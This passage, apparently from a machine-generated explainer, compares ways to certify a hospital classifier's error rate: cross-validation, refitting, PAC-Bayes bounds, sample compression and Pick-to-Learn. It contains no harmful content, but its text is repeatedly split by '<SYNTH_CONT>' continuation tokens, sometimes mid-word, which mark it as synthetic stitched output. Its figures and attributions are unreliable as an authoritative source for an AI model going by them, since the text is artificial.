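That advice applies to the error rate and other scores that average over patients. The c statistic compares sick patients with healthy ones in pairs, and ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only patients in the same fold. With ten stratified folds, the hospital would compare each sick patient with 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Leave-pair-out cross-validation covers every pair, but here it would take 19,600 model fits.

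### Why the folds do not add up to a holdout set of 1,000

Hoeffding's formula needs independent results for one fixed model, so the 3.9-point slack it gives for m = 1,000 does not apply to the 1,000 test results from cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share 800 of their 900 training patients, and each patient helps to train the nine models that test the other folds. An unusual group of patients can therefore affect the results in many folds at once.

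Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the variance of the pooled result as

a₁/n + ((n/k − 1)/n) · a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n) · a₃,

where a₁ is the variance of one patient's result, a₂ is the covariance between two patients in the same fold and a₃ is the covariance between two patients in different folds. The usual formula for a confidence interval keeps only the first term. With 1,000 patients and ten folds, the three terms are 0.001a₁, 0.099a₂ and 0.9a₃. If a₃ were only a thousandth of a₁, the third term alone would nearly double the variance.

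In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 patients with 1,000 measurements each, only four of which affected the outcome. Cross-validation intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The same run can't provide an unbiased correction, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation allows no unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues therefore use nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside subsets of the data to measure how much its error varies. Its intervals had a miss rate close to the intended 10% in many of their examples, which is good evidence for the method but doesn't guarantee the same result on another dataset.

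Other repairs have similar limits. Laber and Murphy (2008), in *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound*, studied samples of 30 and 50, too small to spare a test set, on eight real and four simulated datasets. They found that standard resampling intervals do not reliably reach their stated confidence level. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the error rate, since a slight shift in the fitted model can flip several cases from right to wrong. Their alternative performed better, but its confidence level is also approximate because it relies on a bootstrap estimate. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) benchmarks many such methods because there is little theory about them. For large samples, some intervals are provably correct if the model is stable enough relative to the variability of the score. *The Relative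 Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows that they can be invalid without that condition, which is harder to meet when comparing two models.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) gives a clear example of how badly the pooled result can go wrong. Suppose a fair coin decides each patient's diagnosis, and the model gives every new patient whichever diagnosis was more common in its training data. Its true error is always 50%. Suppose also that leave-one-out cross-validation is run on 1,000 patients, exactly 500 of them sick. Removing a sick patient leaves a healthy majority, so the model wrongly predicts "healthy", and removing a healthy patient leads to the opposite mistake. The model is therefore wrong about every patient, and the estimated error is 100%.

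An exact tie happens in about 2.5% of datasets of this size, which is enough to give leave-one-out a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 8 points, compared with 1.6 points for testing on 1,000 new patients. Nachum and colleagues extend the result to any method that picks the model with the fewest training mistakes. They show that, for some source of data, the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of order √k/n, whereas testing on n new patients would give at most 1/(4n). O'Connell and Speiser's preference for many folds does not conflict with this, because their conditions rule out models that can change drastically when the data from a few patients change together.

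One certificate still holds without extra assumptions. Hoeffding's proof limits the average of an exponential for each fold separately, and because the exponential function is convex, the same limit holds for the average over folds. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (Cornec, 2010) uses this step. The certificate for the pooled error therefore has the slack of a single fold. With five folds of 200 patients, that is 8.7 points, the same as for a 200-patient holdout set. The certificate covers the average true error of the five models, so the hospital could use it if it kept all five and picked one at random for each new patient. Each model would have learned from 800 patients, as with an ordinary holdout set, and the certificate would be no tighter.

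### Refitting on all the data

The hospital wants to use the model trained on all its patients, but cross-validation tests only the five models trained on part of the data. A holdout set has the same problem if the hospital retrains with the held-out patients included. Suppose a model trained on 800 patients makes 20 mistakes on the other 200, which gives a binomial certificate of 14.2% for its error rate. If the hospital then retrains on all 1,000, that certificate applies only to the old model, and the 200 patients can't fairly test the new one because it has trained on them. Harrell describes recombining the data as wise, since the new model is usually better, but notes that it leaves the combined model without validation.

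A holdout guarantee for a model may not hold after the model is refitted on all the data. As a contrived example, suppose the software trains sensibly on fewer than 1,000 records and otherwise classifies everybody as sick. The guarantee for the model trained on 800 patients is valid, but the refitted model is wrong about 98% of patients. More realistically, a procedure that selects its own predictors may choose different ones after the refit.

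The certificate would carry over to the retrained model if we assumed that retraining barely changes the true error. Nachum and colleagues call a procedure loss-stable with parameter β if adding the last m patients to the training data produces an average absolute change in true error of at most β. By Markov's inequality, the change for the hospital's own dataset is then at most β/δ′ with probability at least 1 − δ′.

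Suppose β is 0.1 percentage points, and the hospital splits its failure probability of 0.05 equally between the holdout test and the refit. The holdout certificate becomes 15.0%, and the allowance for the refit is 0.1/0.025 = 4 points. The refitted model's certificate is therefore 19.0%, up from the original 14.2%, even though the average change is very small. The hospital can keep the 14.2% if it assumes that more data never makes its model worse, but learning curves usually support that assumption only on average.

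The hospital also has no good way to check β. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) cites a result by Kim and Barber that limits how well anyone can establish stability just by running a procedure. The risk from refitting may be small in practice. For linear models, Bates and colleagues find that refitting after a split makes confidence intervals slightly too narrow, and they do not consider this a practical concern.

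Loss stability is enough to extend the holdout bound to the refitted model, but not to guarantee the accuracy of the pooled cross-validation estimate. When diagnoses are coin flips, the majority rule is perfectly loss-stable because its true error is 50% however many patients it trains on, yet leave-one-out can still be wrong by 50 percentage points. The older guarantees for cross-validation, which go back to Rogers and Wagner in 1978, apply to procedures whose individual predictions rarely change when a few patients are removed. This theory is less settled than its age suggests, since Nachum and colleagues report errors in two published theorems, from 1997 and 2011.

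### Guarantees for cross-validation and leave-one-out

Some theorems do bound the gap between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the model trained on everybody. Cornec's applies when training picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes from a class with finite VC dimension V, which is the size of the largest group of patients that the class can label in every possible way. The probability that the gap reaches ε is at most the sum of two terms. One resembles Hoeffding's bound for the test fold. The other, which pays for the richness of the class, is

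5 · (2n(1 − p) + 1)^(4V/(1 − p)) · exp(−nε²/64),

where p is the share of patients in each test fold. For the hospital with ten folds, this term is far above 1 for every ε up to 100 points, even with V = 1, so the theorem gives no information. A linear classifier on ten measurements has V = 11, and guaranteeing its estimate to within 10 points at δ = 0.05 would take about five million patients. Cornec calls the result a "sanity-check bound", meant to show that cross-validation is not much worse than the training error.

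*Leave-One-Out Prediction for General Hypothesis Classes* (Qian and Xu, 2026) combines many near-best classifiers into one prediction rule. For every dataset, the rule's leave-one-out error is at most eight times the training error of the best classifier in the class, plus 200·V·ln(n)/n. *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (Gao and Qian, 2026) removes the factor of eight for a rule that chooses among a fixed list of candidate models, and proves that no rule can improve on its bound by more than a constant factor.

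Both results are useless for the hospital because their constants are too large. Qian and Xu's extra term is 138% for 1,000 patients and V = 1. Gao and Qian's constant is 2¹⁵, or 32,768, so with two candidate models, one of them perfect, the bound falls below 100% only after about 22,700 patients. Both results are meant to give the correct rate of improvement with n, and later work might shrink the constants.

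A bigger obstacle is that these theorems bound the leave-one-out error of a special rule, and don't directly bound the gap between an ordinary model's leave-one-out error and its true error. They carry over to new patients only as averages over training sets. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) also proves a leave-one-out bound for arbitrary data and then averages it. Markov's inequality can turn such an average into a guarantee for a single training set, but if the expected true error is 5%, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 is an error of at most 5%/0.05, or 100%. Markov's inequality is not always too pessimistic. Gao and Qian recount that Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that a classic rule with the best possible average error would also have the best high-probability guarantee. Aden-Ali and colleagues refuted this by constructing versions of the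 rule for which the bound from Markov's inequality is about right.

### Certifying a model or certifying a procedure

Cross-validation is easier to defend as an estimate of how well a procedure works, meaning all the steps that turn a dataset into a model. Harrell counts this as an advantage. When those steps include variable selection, a single split validates one example model, while resampling shows how much the selected variables change from one refit to the next.

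Bates and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. Once the patients' measurements are fixed, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so the estimate is independent of the true error. If two hospitals had patients with identical measurements but different outcomes, each could judge its own model just as well using the other's cross-validation result. Both results estimate the average error of the models that the procedure would produce from many such datasets.

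The same holds for the bootstrap and for a split followed by a refit. The distinction matters most when the number of measurements is large relative to the number of patients. If the set of measurements stays fixed while the dataset grows, all the fitted models come to have nearly the same true error, so the distinction matters less.

A researcher comparing methods wants to know about the procedure, but a certificate for a procedure is much harder to get than one for a model. Luo and Barber consider any test that can run the procedure as often as it likes, on real, resampled or artificial data, without analysing how it works. Cross-validation is one such test. They require the test to be valid for every procedure and every source of data, and then ask how often it can certify that the average true error at training size n is below a threshold τ. For a procedure that never makes a mistake,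 the answer with N patients is at most about

δ / (1 − τ)^(N/n).

Suppose the hospital wants to certify that its procedure, trained on 900 patients, has an average true error below 20%. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, even a perfect procedure would be certified at most 6.4% of the time, barely more often than the 5% allowed for a bad one. The hospital could hope to certify the procedure reliably only for training sets of roughly 75 patients or fewer. By contrast, if a perfect model is trained on 800 patients, testing it on the other 200 always certifies that its true error is below 1.5%.

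This is because 1,000 patients contain only one independent training set of 900. Luo and Barber show that a simple test comes close to the limit. It splits the data into separate batches, trains on all but one patient in each batch, and tests on the remaining patient. In the worst case, reusing the data more cleverly adds almost nothing.

Even if the hospital knew its procedure was stable enough that removing one of the 900 patients would change whether the model was right about a new patient at most 0.22% of the time, Luo and Barber's limit would still apply in full. The limit goes away only for procedures so stable that all their models have nearly the same true error. In that case, the hospital can test one finished model on a holdout set and use the result as an estimate for the procedure. The limit also applies only to tests that treat the procedure as a black box, so a mathematical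 analysis of how a particular procedure uses its data could avoid it.

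## The case for a holdout-free certificate: PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can certify a model trained on all 1,000 of the hospital's patients. Luo and Barber's limit does not apply, because the bound covers one trained model instead of a procedure and accounts for how training used the data. The bound also avoids the problem of refitting, since it applies to the final model.

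### Why Hoeffding's inequality fails on training data

If we train on all 1,000 patients and count the model's mistakes on the same patients, adding the Hoeffding slack for m = 1,000 (3.9 points) isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound on its true error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why in terms of bad datasets. For a model chosen in advance, a dataset is bad if the model's observed error on it is more than 3.9 points below its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most 5% of draws are bad for that model. But different models have different bad datasets, and training chooses the model using the data, so it may well choose one for which this dataset is bad.

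In the worst case, as with the program that memorises its training examples, every dataset is bad for the model trained on it. A valid certificate therefore needs one collection of bad datasets that covers every model that training might produce and has total probability at most δ. Theorists call this uniform convergence.

### The Occam bound

The correction for comparing k models on one holdout set already meets this requirement for a short list of models. It works on training data too, since all it needs is that the hospital wrote the list before seeing the data. The models on the list do not have to share the failure probability equally, either. Suppose the hospital gives each model c a weight P(c) in advance, with weights that add up to at most 1, and gives the certificate for c a failure probability of δ·P(c). The chance that any certificate fails is then at most δ. With probability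 at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

R(c) ≤ R̂(c) + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of training examples. This is the Occam bound. Because it holds for all the models at once, the hospital can look at its patients and then pick whichever model it likes.

Langford applies it to the weather classifier. The holdout bound put that classifier's true error between 26% and 50% at δ = 0.1. If the same 100 days had been training data, and the forecaster had given the classifier a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the interval would widen only slightly, to between 22% and 54%.

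Suppose the hospital's list contains every rule that flags a patient when two measurements both exceed their cut-offs. With ten measurements and 32 possible cut-offs for each, there are 46,080 rules. If they all have equal weight, the slack on 1,000 training patients is 8.3 points, slightly less than the 8.7 points from a 200-patient holdout set, and the hospital can use every patient to find the best rule.

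The weights can also be based on the length of each model's description. This gives the bound its name, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. A model that takes b bits to write down, in a code chosen in advance, can have a weight of 2^−b, so each bit adds 0.69 to ln(1/P(c)). A logistic regression with ten measurements has 11 coefficients, which take up 352 bits at the usual 32 bits each and raise the slack to 35 points. For a neural network with millions of coefficients, the bound is far above 100% unless the network is compressed enormously.

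Langford proves that nobody can improve the Occam bound much in general, because there are learning problems where it fails almost as often as δ permits. In those problems, the models make their mistakes independently of one another. Real models often agree on nearly every patient, and the bound is then looser than necessary because it reserves a separate failure probability for each model. If all the models on the list were identical, an ordinary holdout bound would be valid.

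### From single models to distributions over models

The PAC-Bayes bound reduces this waste by certifying a distribution of models. The prior P is now a probability distribution over all possible models, which the hospital chooses before seeing the data. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior Q. To classify a patient, the hospital draws a model at random from Q and uses its answer. Despite the names, Q can be any distribution and doesn't have to follow from P by Bayes's rule.

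The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior Q from the prior P, written KL(Q‖P). It is the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over models c drawn from Q. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 models. A posterior that always uses one of them has a KL divergence of ln 1,024, or 6.9, the same penalty as in the Occam bound. If 16 of the models fit the patients about equally well, a posterior spread evenly over those 16 has a KL divergence of ln 64, or 4.2.

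This also works for models with real-valued coefficients, which a list can't cover without rounding. A common choice is to make both distributions normal, each centred on its own set of coefficients, with the same standard deviation σ for every coefficient. The KL divergence is then d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the two centres. It depends on how far training moved the coefficients, and only indirectly on how many there are.

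Write R(Q) for the average true error of models drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) for their average observed error on n examples. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give the standard form of the bound, known as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q satisfy

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The small kl on the left is the function from the Chernoff bound, and a computer again finds the largest R(Q) that fits. Replacing kl(q‖p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)² gives a looser version that is easier to read:

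R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof starts from a 2004 result by Andreas Maurer that, for any single model, the average of exp(n·kl(R̂‖R)) over random datasets is at most 2√n. Because the prior P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds if we also average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the hospital's actual dataset is then at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

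The next step moves from the prior P to the posterior Q. For any quantity f that depends on the model, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Intuitively, if the average of exp(f) under P is small, models with a large f are rare under P, so a posterior that concentrates on them must have a large KL divergence from P. Setting f = n·kl(R̂‖R) gives the right-hand side of the bound. Finally, because kl is convex, its value at the two error rates averaged under Q is at most its own average under Q.

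Only the Markov step can fail, and it involves only the prior. If it holds, the inequality holds for every posterior, including one the hospital chose by looking at the same patients. The hospital can train fifty posteriors from one prior, compute their certificates on the same patients and keep the best, without correcting for the choice. It can also adjust its training after seeing each certificate, whereas with a holdout set every such adjustment would loosen the certificate.

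In ln(2√n/δ), ln(1/δ) is the usual term for the confidence level, and ln(2√n) comes from Maurer's bound. On large datasets, ln(2√n) hardly matters after division by n. With 1,000 patients, though, it is 4.1, more than the 3.0 for ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05. Whether ln(2√n) is necessary has been an open question since 2002, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* still lists it as open when the posterior is a single model. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from this general style of proof can be tighter than the formula without ln(2√n).

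### Training the prior on part of the data

The difficulty is choosing a prior that keeps the KL divergence small. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that the prior must in essence predict the posterior, which is hard without data. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, calculate the minimum weight the prior must place on accurate models under a PAC-Bayes bound due to Olivier Catoni.

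With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, their formula can give a certificate of 10% only if the prior puts at least one 50-millionth of its weight on models with an observed error of 20% or less. For a certificate of 5%, at least 6.7% of the prior's weight must be on models with an observed error of 10% or less. A neural network with random coefficients is unlikely to meet the second requirement on most real problems, so the prior has to contain some knowledge of the task.

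The usual solution is to train the prior on some of the patients. The hospital could do this in three steps:

1. Split the 1,000 patients at random into two halves. Train a model on the first half, and centre the prior on its coefficients.
2. Start the posterior at the prior and continue training on all 1,000 patients.
3. Compute the certificate on the second half only, which is the bound set.

In the formula, n becomes 500 and R̂(Q) becomes the observed error on the bound set, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes. Sicilia and colleagues used this method on skin-lesion images, training the prior on half of the images for 30 passes and the posterior on all of them for another 90.

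The certificate is valid because the bound's only rule about the data is that the prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The hospital could follow this rule by locking away the second half of the records until it had saved the prior. The prior is then a fixed distribution and the bound set is a fresh sample. The posterior can depend on both halves, because the bound holds for every posterior. Training the posterior on the bound set tends to make its observed error there too low, and the KL term makes up for this.

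Dziugaite and colleagues give a small example in which the split is essential. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in which most measurements are noise, and the earliest examples have the most influence on its coefficients. Even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data source, but without the examples, gives an expected bound above 100%. If the prior can use the first 24 examples, the expected bound falls to about 15%, although only 76 examples remain to compute it.

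The prior can also learn from the data without a split. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes a method by Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who learn the prior from the whole training set with an algorithm whose output barely changes when one example changes. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) builds on this idea, using training methods designed to protect individuals' privacy. The certificate must then allow for whatever the prior learned about the examples. Boll, Zeilmann and colleagues chose splitting in *Self-Certifying Classification by Linearized Deep Assignment* (2022) because it is simpler, but noted that it may use the data less efficiently.

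### How small the KL term must be

If the posterior stays at the prior, the KL term is zero, and the hospital has trained a randomised model on 500 patients and tested it on the other 500, the bound set. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is then the Chernoff holdout bound for 500 test patients with ln(2√500)/500 added to the right-hand side. In the square-root form, the slack is 8.2 points, compared with 5.5 for Hoeffding's bound. Any advantage over a holdout bound must therefore come from improving the model by moving the posterior away from the prior.

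Movement increases the slack. The last column of this table gives the size of the holdout set with the same Hoeffding slack, at δ = 0.05:

| KL term | Slack with 500 patients in the bound set | Equivalent holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 points | 220 patients |
| 1 | 8.8 points | 192 patients |
| 5 | 10.9 points | 127 patients |
| 8.2 | 12.2 points | 100 patients |
| 20 | 16.4 points | 56 patients |
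| 50 | 23.8 points | 26 patients |

Suppose the alternative is to train on 900 patients and hold out 100. At equal observed error, the PAC-Bayes certificate is lower than the holdout bound only if the KL term is below about 8.2. With 200 patients held out, the KL term would have to be below 0.7. The requirement is also stricter if both methods use their sharper bounds. If both models have an observed error of 10%, the binomial tail bound on 100 held-out patients is 16.4%, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is lower only if the KL term is below about 1.6.

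When the bell curves have equal width, a KL term of 8.2 corresponds to moving the centre an overall distance of about four standard deviations across all the coefficients. Sicilia and colleagues set σ to 0.01, and one of their networks has more than ten million coefficients. On the hospital's 500-patient bound set, those coefficients could move an overall distance of only 0.04 before a 100-patient holdout set became the better choice.

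The comparison assumes equal observed error, but the hospital might gain if a posterior trained on 1,000 patients makes fewer mistakes than a model trained on 900. Each point of reduction in observed error offsets about a point of slack. With a limited KL term, however, the second half of the patients can only adjust a model trained mostly on the first half.

Using more of the data to learn the prior usually gives a better prior and a smaller KL term, but it leaves a smaller bound set. Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets with different splits, and the posterior's error fell sharply as the prior's share rose to about 90%. Their best randomised network on CIFAR-10 had an error of about 20% and a certificate of about 23%, while an ordinary network of the same design had an error of about 16%. When 90% of the data is used for the prior, the bound set is no larger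 than a typical holdout set, although its examples are still used in training.

### Self-certified learning

Self-certified learning aims to use every example both to train a model and to certify it, and it goes a step further by making the certificate the training target. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call their method PAC-Bayes with Backprop. Instead of adjusting a network only to reduce its training loss, the method adjusts the posterior to reduce a PAC-Bayes bound, so a change to the coefficients that increases the KL term must lower the loss by enough to offset the increase. Training uses a smooth loss because a count of mistakes changes in jumps, but the final certificate is based on the count.

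Here the bound limits overfitting during training, which normally takes a separate tuning set, and then provides the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that this could remove the need to hold out data both for choosing a model's settings and for the final test. The cardiovascular guide's 70/20/10 split would leave the hospital with 14 sick patients for training, so on a small dataset, doing without a tuning set could matter more than doing without a test set.

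The case for a PAC-Bayes certificate is strongest when a model's accuracy is still rising steeply with more training data. If another hundred patients would barely change the model, a hospital is better off using them as a holdout set, which gives a simpler and often tighter certificate. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as still significantly weaker than the estimates from an ordinary train/test split. The comparison is unfair to the bounds, because an estimate carries no guarantee, but it is a reason not to expect a certificate close to the true error.

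### The argument from explanation

A second argument for PAC-Bayes bounds doesn't depend on saving data. Sicilia and colleagues object that a holdout result doesn't explain why a model works on new patients. They argue that an explanation would help researchers design better methods and give doctors more confidence in the model.

Their explanation concerns flat minima. Training adjusts a neural network's coefficients to lower its loss until it reaches a minimum, where small changes no longer help. Small changes to the coefficients barely affect the error around a flat minimum but raise it quickly around a sharp one. A long-standing hypothesis is that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and Sicilia and colleagues cite large experiments suggesting that sharpness may be a useful indicator of how well a network will do.

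A good PAC-Bayes certificate is evidence of a flat minimum. The model's coefficients are drawn at random from a region around the centre of the posterior, so a low average error means that most networks in the region work well. The region can't be tiny, because the prior has a fixed width and a much narrower posterior would have a large KL term. Sicilia and colleagues treat the result as practical advice to look for flat minima, comparing it to a doctor's advice to cut down on salt.

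Whether this matters depends on what the bound is for. Nagarajan distinguishes three purposes: explaining why a training method works, predicting how well a model will do, and improving the method. A holdout bound doesn't help with explanation, because it uses a model's results on held-out patients to show that it does well on unseen patients, without showing how training produced such a model. Nagarajan suggests that an explanation should use no more information than the training method had, though he questions this principle at the end of his thesis.

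Nagarajan considers a holdout bound a reasonable choice for prediction because it is so precise, and he says a numerically tight bound is critical in high-stakes applications. A bound used to improve a method need not be tight, as long as training with it produces better models. PAC-Bayes with Backprop is a direct attempt to improve models this way.

A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier wants to predict its error, and explaining that error is at most a secondary benefit. Dziugaite and colleagues, who work on PAC-Bayes bounds, also distinguish prediction from explanation. They call a holdout bound "useless for understanding", but if the goal is the tightest bound on a classifier's error, they recommend using most of any extra data for training and a small fraction for a Hoeffding-style test.

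Another serious objection is that if the prior has trained on half of the data, it must already do well on new patients for the certificate to be good, and the bound doesn't explain why it does. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses" generalisation, meaning success on new data, without giving insight into it. They add that the narrow priors needed for tight certificates keep the posterior almost exactly where the prior was. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about earlier bounds with trained priors, because a plain Hoeffding bound on the prior alone accounts for nearly all of their strength.

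That work prefers priors that do not depend on the data and that favour networks with short descriptions. A tight certificate from such a prior is more informative, because it shows that the trained network is simple in a sense chosen beforehand. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but attribute it to compression, and hold that the PAC-Bayes bound only turns that compression into a number. The explanatory argument is therefore weakest for the priors that give the tightest certificates, which are also the ones a hospital would use.

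### Conditions and costs

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, but for only one prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several splits, giving the prior between 50% and 80% of the data, and kept the one with the best certificate. Each split produces a different prior and a different bound set, so the best of four certificates can fail more often than any one of them. As when comparing models on a holdout set, the remedy is to divide the failure probability δ among the candidates. With four splits, each certificate gets δ/4, which adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the numerator of the bound. For a 500-patient bound set and a KL term of zero, the slack rises from 8.2 points to 9.0. The hospital needs the same correction if it chooses the prior's width σ by comparing certificates. Dziugaite and colleagues found that such corrections loosened the bound negligibly, but their datasets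 had tens of thousands of examples.

This approach takes more computation than an ordinary network, for three reasons that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list. The model has twice as many parameters, because each coefficient needs a centre and a width. The training objective takes longer to compute. The average error over all the networks in the posterior cannot be calculated exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. They drew 150,000 networks for each certificate and allowed an extra failure probability of 0.01 for sampling error. They consider this amount of computation manageable on small datasets. Boll and colleagues reduce it by randomising only one small part of the network, so that the rest of the calculation needs doing only once.

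The hospital would also need to keep a record of the split and a dated copy of the prior to convince an outsider that it had fixed the prior before using the bound set.

Finally, the certificate covers only the randomised model. A hospital using that model would have to draw new coefficients for every patient, and the same records could be classified as "sick" one time and "healthy" the next. Most hospitals would prefer to use the single network at the centre of the posterior. In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, that network's test error was close to the randomised model's, but the PAC-Bayes bound does not guarantee this. Langford notes that the bound carries over to the original classifier only if replacing the random draw with a majority vote does not increase the true error, which is not always the case but may be in practice.

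## Other certificates that need no labelled holdout set

Several certificates besides PAC-Bayes bounds allow training on every labelled patient and apply to ordinary models instead of randomised ones. Researchers have mostly tested the recent ones on tens of thousands of examples or more, and some of them give no information with only 1,000 patients.

### Sample compression

Some training methods use only a small part of the data to determine the model. A support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary between two classes, and only the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where it goes. Training again on just those examples would produce the same model. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 that the remaining examples can serve as test data.

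Suppose the hospital can rebuild its model from only 10 of its 1,000 patients. If it had picked the ten at random, the other 990 would be an ordinary holdout set with a Hoeffding slack of 3.9 points. But training used all 1,000 patients to pick the ten, perhaps because the resulting model did well on the other 990. The remedy is to divide δ among all the models that training could have picked, as when choosing among several models on one holdout set. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten patients from 1,000, and each gives a model.

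Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a recent form of the bound. If k of the n examples are enough to rebuild the model, and R̂ is its observed error on the other m = n − k, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln(n choose k) + 2 ln(k + 1) + ln(π²/6) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

The first logarithm accounts for the choice of which examples to keep. The next two account for not having fixed k in advance, and the last also appears in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. For the hospital's ten patients, the numerator is 66.4, of which the first logarithm contributes 53.9. The slack is 18.3 points, compared with 8.7 for a 200-patient holdout set. Even a model that the hospital could rebuild from a single patient would have a slack of 8.9 points.

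As with holdout sets, the binomial tail gives a tighter bound. If the model makes no mistakes on the 990 patients, its certificate is 6.1%, compared with 1.5% for a model that makes no mistakes on 200 holdout patients.

### Pick-to-Learn

Most models, neural networks in particular, depend on every example they train on. Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, can wrap around almost any training method so that the result depends on only a few examples:

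1. Start with an initial model and an empty training set.
2. Run the model on all the patients outside the training set, and move the one it handles worst into the set.
3. Retrain on the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model handles all the remaining patients well enough, or until the set reaches a size fixed in advance.

The final model has trained only on the patients in the set, so the sample compression bound applies. Pick-to-Learn also has a much tighter bound of its own, because deleting a patient that the algorithm never picked wouldn't change the run, which isn't true of an arbitrary way of choosing ten patients. This tighter bound depends only on the number of patients in the set plus the number of mistakes on the rest, so adding a patient to the set raises the bound exactly as much as a mistake does.

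With ten patients in the set and no mistakes on the other 990, the certificate is 2.2%. With ten in the set and 20 mistakes, it is just under 5%, compared with about 11% from the general sample compression bound. An ordinary holdout test with the same observed error, 4 mistakes in 200, gives a slightly lower certificate of 4.5%, and its model was trained on 800 patients. Pick-to-Learn would do better only if training on ten well-chosen patients gave a better model than training on 800 random ones, or if it needed fewer than ten.

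### Model compression

The Occam bound loosens as a model's description gets longer, so it is useful for a neural network only after drastic compression. Bazinet and colleagues used SubLoRA, a compression method developed by Sanae Lotfi and co-authors. They trained a network on part of the data and froze it. Further training could then adjust it only through a few hundred numbers, which they rounded to a handful of possible values and encoded as compactly as possible.

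On CIFAR-10, the adjustments to a ResNet18 (a standard image network with millions of coefficients) took up about 30 bytes. The compressed network had a test error of 15.0% and a certificate of 20.2% at δ = 0.01. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a smaller network had a test error of 0.9% and a certificate of 2.5%.

These certificates rely on freezing a network that was already good. For CIFAR-10, the first stage used half of the training images, and the second stage barely improved the network under the settings that gave the best certificate, so the researchers in effect trained on one half and tested on the other.

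The hospital has too few patients for this. If it trained on 500 and described the later adjustments in 30 bytes, the certificate would guarantee only an error rate of at most 30%, even if the model made no mistakes on the other 500. The certificate also covers only the compressed model.

### Certifying one model through another

A certificate for a simple model can be extended to a better one if the two nearly always agree. Whenever the better model is wrong about a patient, either the simple model is also wrong or the two disagree. The better model's true error is therefore at most the simple model's true error plus the probability that they disagree. The hospital can measure disagreement on unlabelled patients, as long as it didn't use them to build either model. The binomial tail bound then converts the number of disagreements into an upper limit on that probability.

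This gives a certificate for a model refitted on all the data. Suppose again that a model trained on 800 patients makes 20 mistakes on the other 200, and that the hospital then retrains on all 1,000. With half of δ for each bound, the first model's certificate is 15.0%. If the two models disagree on 40 of 2,000 unlabelled patients, the probability of disagreement is at most 2.7%, so the retrained model's certificate is the sum, 17.7%. This bound does not assume that the training procedure is stable.

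However, every disagreement counts as a new mistake, even when the retrained model has corrected an old one, so the better model's certificate is always worse than the simple model's.

Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, tested the idea on public datasets, some of them very small, using a theorem Kääriäinen published the same year. They removed the labels from a tenth of each dataset to get unlabelled examples, and set δ to 0.01. On a dataset of 435 voting records, a classifier trained with some labelled records held out had an error of 4.5% and a certificate of 23.0%. Training on all the labelled records lowered the error to 2.3% but raised the certificate to 40.5%. Much of the rise came from having only 44 unlabelled records, which would add 11 points even if the two classifiers never disagreed. Under the same condition, 1,000 unlabelled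 records would add half a point.

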